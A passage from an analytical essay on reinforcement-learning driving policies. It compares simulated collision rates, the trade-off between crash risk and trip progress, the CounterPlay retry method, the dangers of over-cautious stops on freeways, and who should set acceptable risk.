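| Same policy | Rule-based cars | 8 seconds | 0.01% of scenes | Avoidable and at fault |
| Sisask and colleagues, better policy | Rule-based cars | 8 seconds | 2.20% of scenes | Any contact |
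| Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025 | Copies | 9 seconds | 0.44% of vehicles | Any contact |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, 2026, no human data | Replayed humans | 9 seconds | 2.1% of scenes | At fault |
| Same method, 30 minutes of human data | Replayed humans | 9 seconds | 0.7% of scenes | At fault |
| Same policy | Copies | 9 seconds | 0.2% of scenes | Any contact |

Gigaflow's policy has three very different incident rates. In Waymax it drove 44,097 eight-second scenes, 98 hours in total, and had 187 collisions, or one every 31 minutes. The researchers watched all 187 and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault, which gives one every 20 hours. When driving among copies of itself, the same policy had an incident every 17.5 years, nearly 300,000 times less often than it collided in Waymax.

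Much of this gap comes from the test scenes. In 42 percent of the 187 collisions, the scene began with the car already overlapping something, usually a pedestrian. In another 56 percent, a rule-based vehicle caused a collision the car couldn't avoid, for example by swerving into it. The recorded human drivers score 0.61 percent on this test. They can't have crashed that often, so errors in the recordings probably account for most of that rate. Any-contact rates near half a percent therefore mainly reflect flaws in the test.

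Researchers choose test scenes because something happens in them. When Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose from 0.7 percent to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent. A nine-second scene can also miss dangers that take longer to develop, such as a car slowly drifting into a queue. Converting these percentages into crashes per kilometre requires knowing how often each kind of scene occurs on the road.

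### Reinforcement learning in cars on the road

The results so far come from simulation, and companies with cars on the road have disclosed only parts of how they train their driving software. Waymo's researchers reported in 2023 that, in the hardest simulated scenes, a policy trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning failed 38 percent less often than one trained by imitation alone. Waymo has also said that it trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. Tesla has described a learned simulator that can support reinforcement learning, but not in enough detail for outsiders to judge how much it has contributed to the way its cars drive.

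In 2018, Wayve, a British company, used reinforcement learning to teach a real car to follow a lane. The reward was the distance the car drove before the safety driver took over. That demonstration is weak evidence about Wayve's current product. In 2025, Nvidia published Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that learns first from recordings and then by reinforcement learning, partly to make its written reasoning match the path it chooses.

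None of these disclosures compares road crash rates with and without reinforcement learning. Waymo's low injury rate shows only that a system trained partly by reinforcement learning can have few crashes. It can't show how many crashes reinforcement learning prevented, or how safely the policy would drive without the rest of the system.

### The frontier between safety and progress

A policy is on the frontier if every other available policy that crashes less also makes less progress. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' results on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from recorded driving, allow a small comparison. PDM-Hybrid and Diffusion-ES are planners by other groups. Higher scores are better in both columns.

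| Policy | Progress | Avoiding at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 90.2 | 98.1 |
| Diffusion-ES | 91.2 | 97.7 |
| Gigaflow | 93.6 | 98.4 |

PDM-Hybrid and Diffusion-ES trade off collision avoidance against progress, while Gigaflow's policy is ahead on both. But its 0.3-point lead in collision avoidance amounts to about three of the 1,118 scenes. Its lead in progress is much larger and accounts for more of its higher overall score.

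Because Gigaflow's policy takes its reward settings as an input, an operator can make it more cautious or aggressive without retraining it. In principle, one network can therefore produce a curve of crash rate against trip time. Sisask and colleagues measured part of the effect during training, with a crash setting drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Pairs in which at least one car had a setting below 0.1 made up 19 percent of all pairs but were involved in 49 percent of collisions, so they collided about four times as often as other pairs.

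Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above 0.25 made no difference. Once a car gains nothing by leaving the road, a larger penalty can't make it better at steering, so only a more capable policy would reduce the remaining departures.

The discount factor also sets an exchange rate between delay and collision risk, perhaps without the designer intending it. Gigaflow's is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so a waypoint worth 1 point now is worth 0.82 if the car waits a minute. Suppose the car can go now at 10 metres per second, with probability q of a collision, or wait a minute for a gap that is certain to be safe. If we count only the next waypoint and set α to 3, a car that collides loses 4 points and the waypoint. Going is then worth 1 − 5q and waiting is worth 0.82, so the car goes whenever q is below 0.036, or about 1 in 28.

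No passenger would accept that risk to save a minute. The policy's incident rate is still very low, presumably because such choices seldom arise in its simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues knew about this impatience and limited red lights in training to 10 seconds so that the policy would not learn to run them. On a busy real road, a safe gap may take much longer to appear.

### Moving along the frontier or improving both

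A larger crash penalty, a longer following distance and a more cautious setting all reduce crashes by giving up progress. To show that a method improves on this trade-off, researchers have to compare policies at equal progress or at equal crash rates. In tests by Hu, Chen and colleagues, an ordinary Lagrangian method lowered the safety cost but completed fewer trips, while their method improved both.

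The policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained with human data is harder to classify. It took an average of 6.4 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 3.8 seconds for the policy trained without human data. Over the same distance, it therefore drove at about 59 percent of the other policy's speed, with 35 percent of the kinetic energy, which could explain some of the reduction in both the number and the severity of collisions. Testing both policies at the same pace would separate the effect of speed from the other effects of human data. However, the faster policy drove far ahead of the recorded humans, so ordinary drivers already take most of the extra time that the slower policy needs.

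*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* gives an example in which a more capable policy needs less caution. One version of its camera-based policy yields to nearby vehicles and often gets stuck. The version trained by self-play brakes in time when the car ahead slows and steers around it once it has stopped.

In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove unnecessary caution directly. They observe that most failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts in which the car keeps giving way or stays deadlocked with another car. Training the policy for longer mostly repeats the same behaviour. After each failure, their method returns to an earlier moment and retries the task in five styles, from cautious to aggressive.

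It chooses that moment using the network's own estimate of future reward. If V_max is the highest estimate before the failure and V_f the estimate at the failure, the method restarts from the latest saved moment at which the estimate was at least

V_max − ρ(V_max − V_f),

where ρ is between 0 and 1. A small ρ restarts the car when its prospects still looked good, and a large one restarts it closer to the failure. The method keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road that would not have done so otherwise, or does so sooner. It then repeats the run with new random numbers. If that also succeeds, the policy learns to drive this way in its normal style.

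The starting policy had trained on 100 billion simulated steps, and CounterPlay added 1 billion more. Wei and colleagues report that the added training resolved a substantial fraction of the timeouts and gave the best scores in all eight kinds of traffic on their benchmark. It also balanced completion and safety better than further self-play or a switch to the aggressive style. A plausible explanation is that a car that waits forever at a safe gap loses progress without gaining safety. A brief assertive move can fix that, while an aggressive style would add risk throughout the trip.

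The safety check is too weak to protect against rare crashes, though. A manoeuvre that causes a collision one time in 100 has a 98 percent chance of passing both the retry and the repeat. One that causes a collision one time in 10,000 almost always passes, and the policy then learns to use it routinely. The benchmark can't rule this out either, because each of its two parts has about 1,000 scenes, and a perfect result on that many would show only that the collision probability is below 0.3 percent per scene.

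### When caution causes crashes

Counting only the collisions a car drives into can hide the danger of a policy that stops whenever it is uncertain. A review of 78 serious Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 raises excessive caution as a safety concern, and includes a crash involving a car that had stopped on US 101, a Californian freeway. The review must be using a broader definition of "serious" than Waymo's data hub, which counts three serious crashes away from freeways in the fleet's whole history.

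Suppose a driver at 65 mph notices a stationary car 80 metres ahead, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The driver needs 104 metres to stop, so hits the car at 41 mph. On a 25 mph street, the same driver would need only 26 metres. Stopping in its lane can therefore be a sensible fallback for an automated car in a city but a dangerous one on a freeway, where the car needs to reach the shoulder or an exit first.

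Even rare needless stops can matter. If a car stops in a freeway lane once in 100,000 miles, and one such stop in 1,000 leads to a fatal crash, these stops alone cause 10⁻⁸ fatal crashes per mile, which is about the average human rate for all causes. A designer who trains or selects policies by at-fault collisions may miss these crashes and so reward needless braking.

In cities, Waymo's cars have about half as many rear-end injury crashes as human drivers would, so its record there doesn't suggest a general problem of this kind. But that record excludes freeways, where a stop is most dangerous.

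A cautious policy can also drive badly. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Autoware was slow and unsafe, so a better policy could have improved both speed and safety.

### Who should set the exchange rate?

Each further crash costs more to prevent as crashes become rarer. In the earlier example, policy A crashes once in 100,000 trips and policy B once in 10 million. Suppose B takes a minute longer per trip and passengers value their time at $20 an hour. Over 10 million trips, the extra time costs $3.3 million and prevents 99 crashes, or about $34,000 per crash. If policy C takes a minute longer than B and crashes once in a billion trips, each further crash it prevents costs about $3.4 million.

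At the US valuation of $11.6 million for preventing a death, both steps are worth the delay if every crash is fatal, but neither is if nearly all crashes cause only minor damage. The amount of delay accepted to prevent a crash therefore has to depend on the crash's severity. A single collision penalty such as Gigaflow's can reflect severity only crudely, through its speed term.

Passengers shouldn't be the ones to choose the rate, because they get all of the time saved while pedestrians and other drivers bear part of the risk. A company has a similar conflict, since faster trips let each car earn more. It makes more sense for a public authority to limit the probability of catastrophe at each level of severity, and for the company to choose the fastest policy within those limits. With a reward-conditioned policy, the safety case would have to cover every setting the operator or passenger can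 select.

Such a limit should also account for delays to other people. Suppose an over-cautious car blocks a street once in 10,000 trips and holds up 50 vehicles for ten minutes. That is 500 vehicle-minutes of delay, or an average of only three seconds per taxi trip. If one of the 50 vehicles is an ambulance, the harm may be much greater than the average reflects, and it won't appear in any crash record. Regulators could count blocked roads separately, especially those that delay emergency services.

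Slow trips can also endanger people by sending passengers back to human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and estimates that human drivers would have 3.8. Suppose a more cautious release cuts Waymo's rate by 10 percent but slows trips enough that some passengers switch to human-driven cars. If just over 2 percent of Waymo's miles shift to human drivers, the total number of injury crashes stays the same, and any larger shift increases it. With the lower human rate from the IIHS study, the break-even shift is about 7.5 percent.

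This calculation favours speed only if the system has proved safer than the drivers it replaces and its passengers would otherwise travel by car. If a new system's crash rate is unknown, losing a passenger may prevent an injury. Even for Waymo, the calculation covers injuries on city streets, not deaths or freeway driving.
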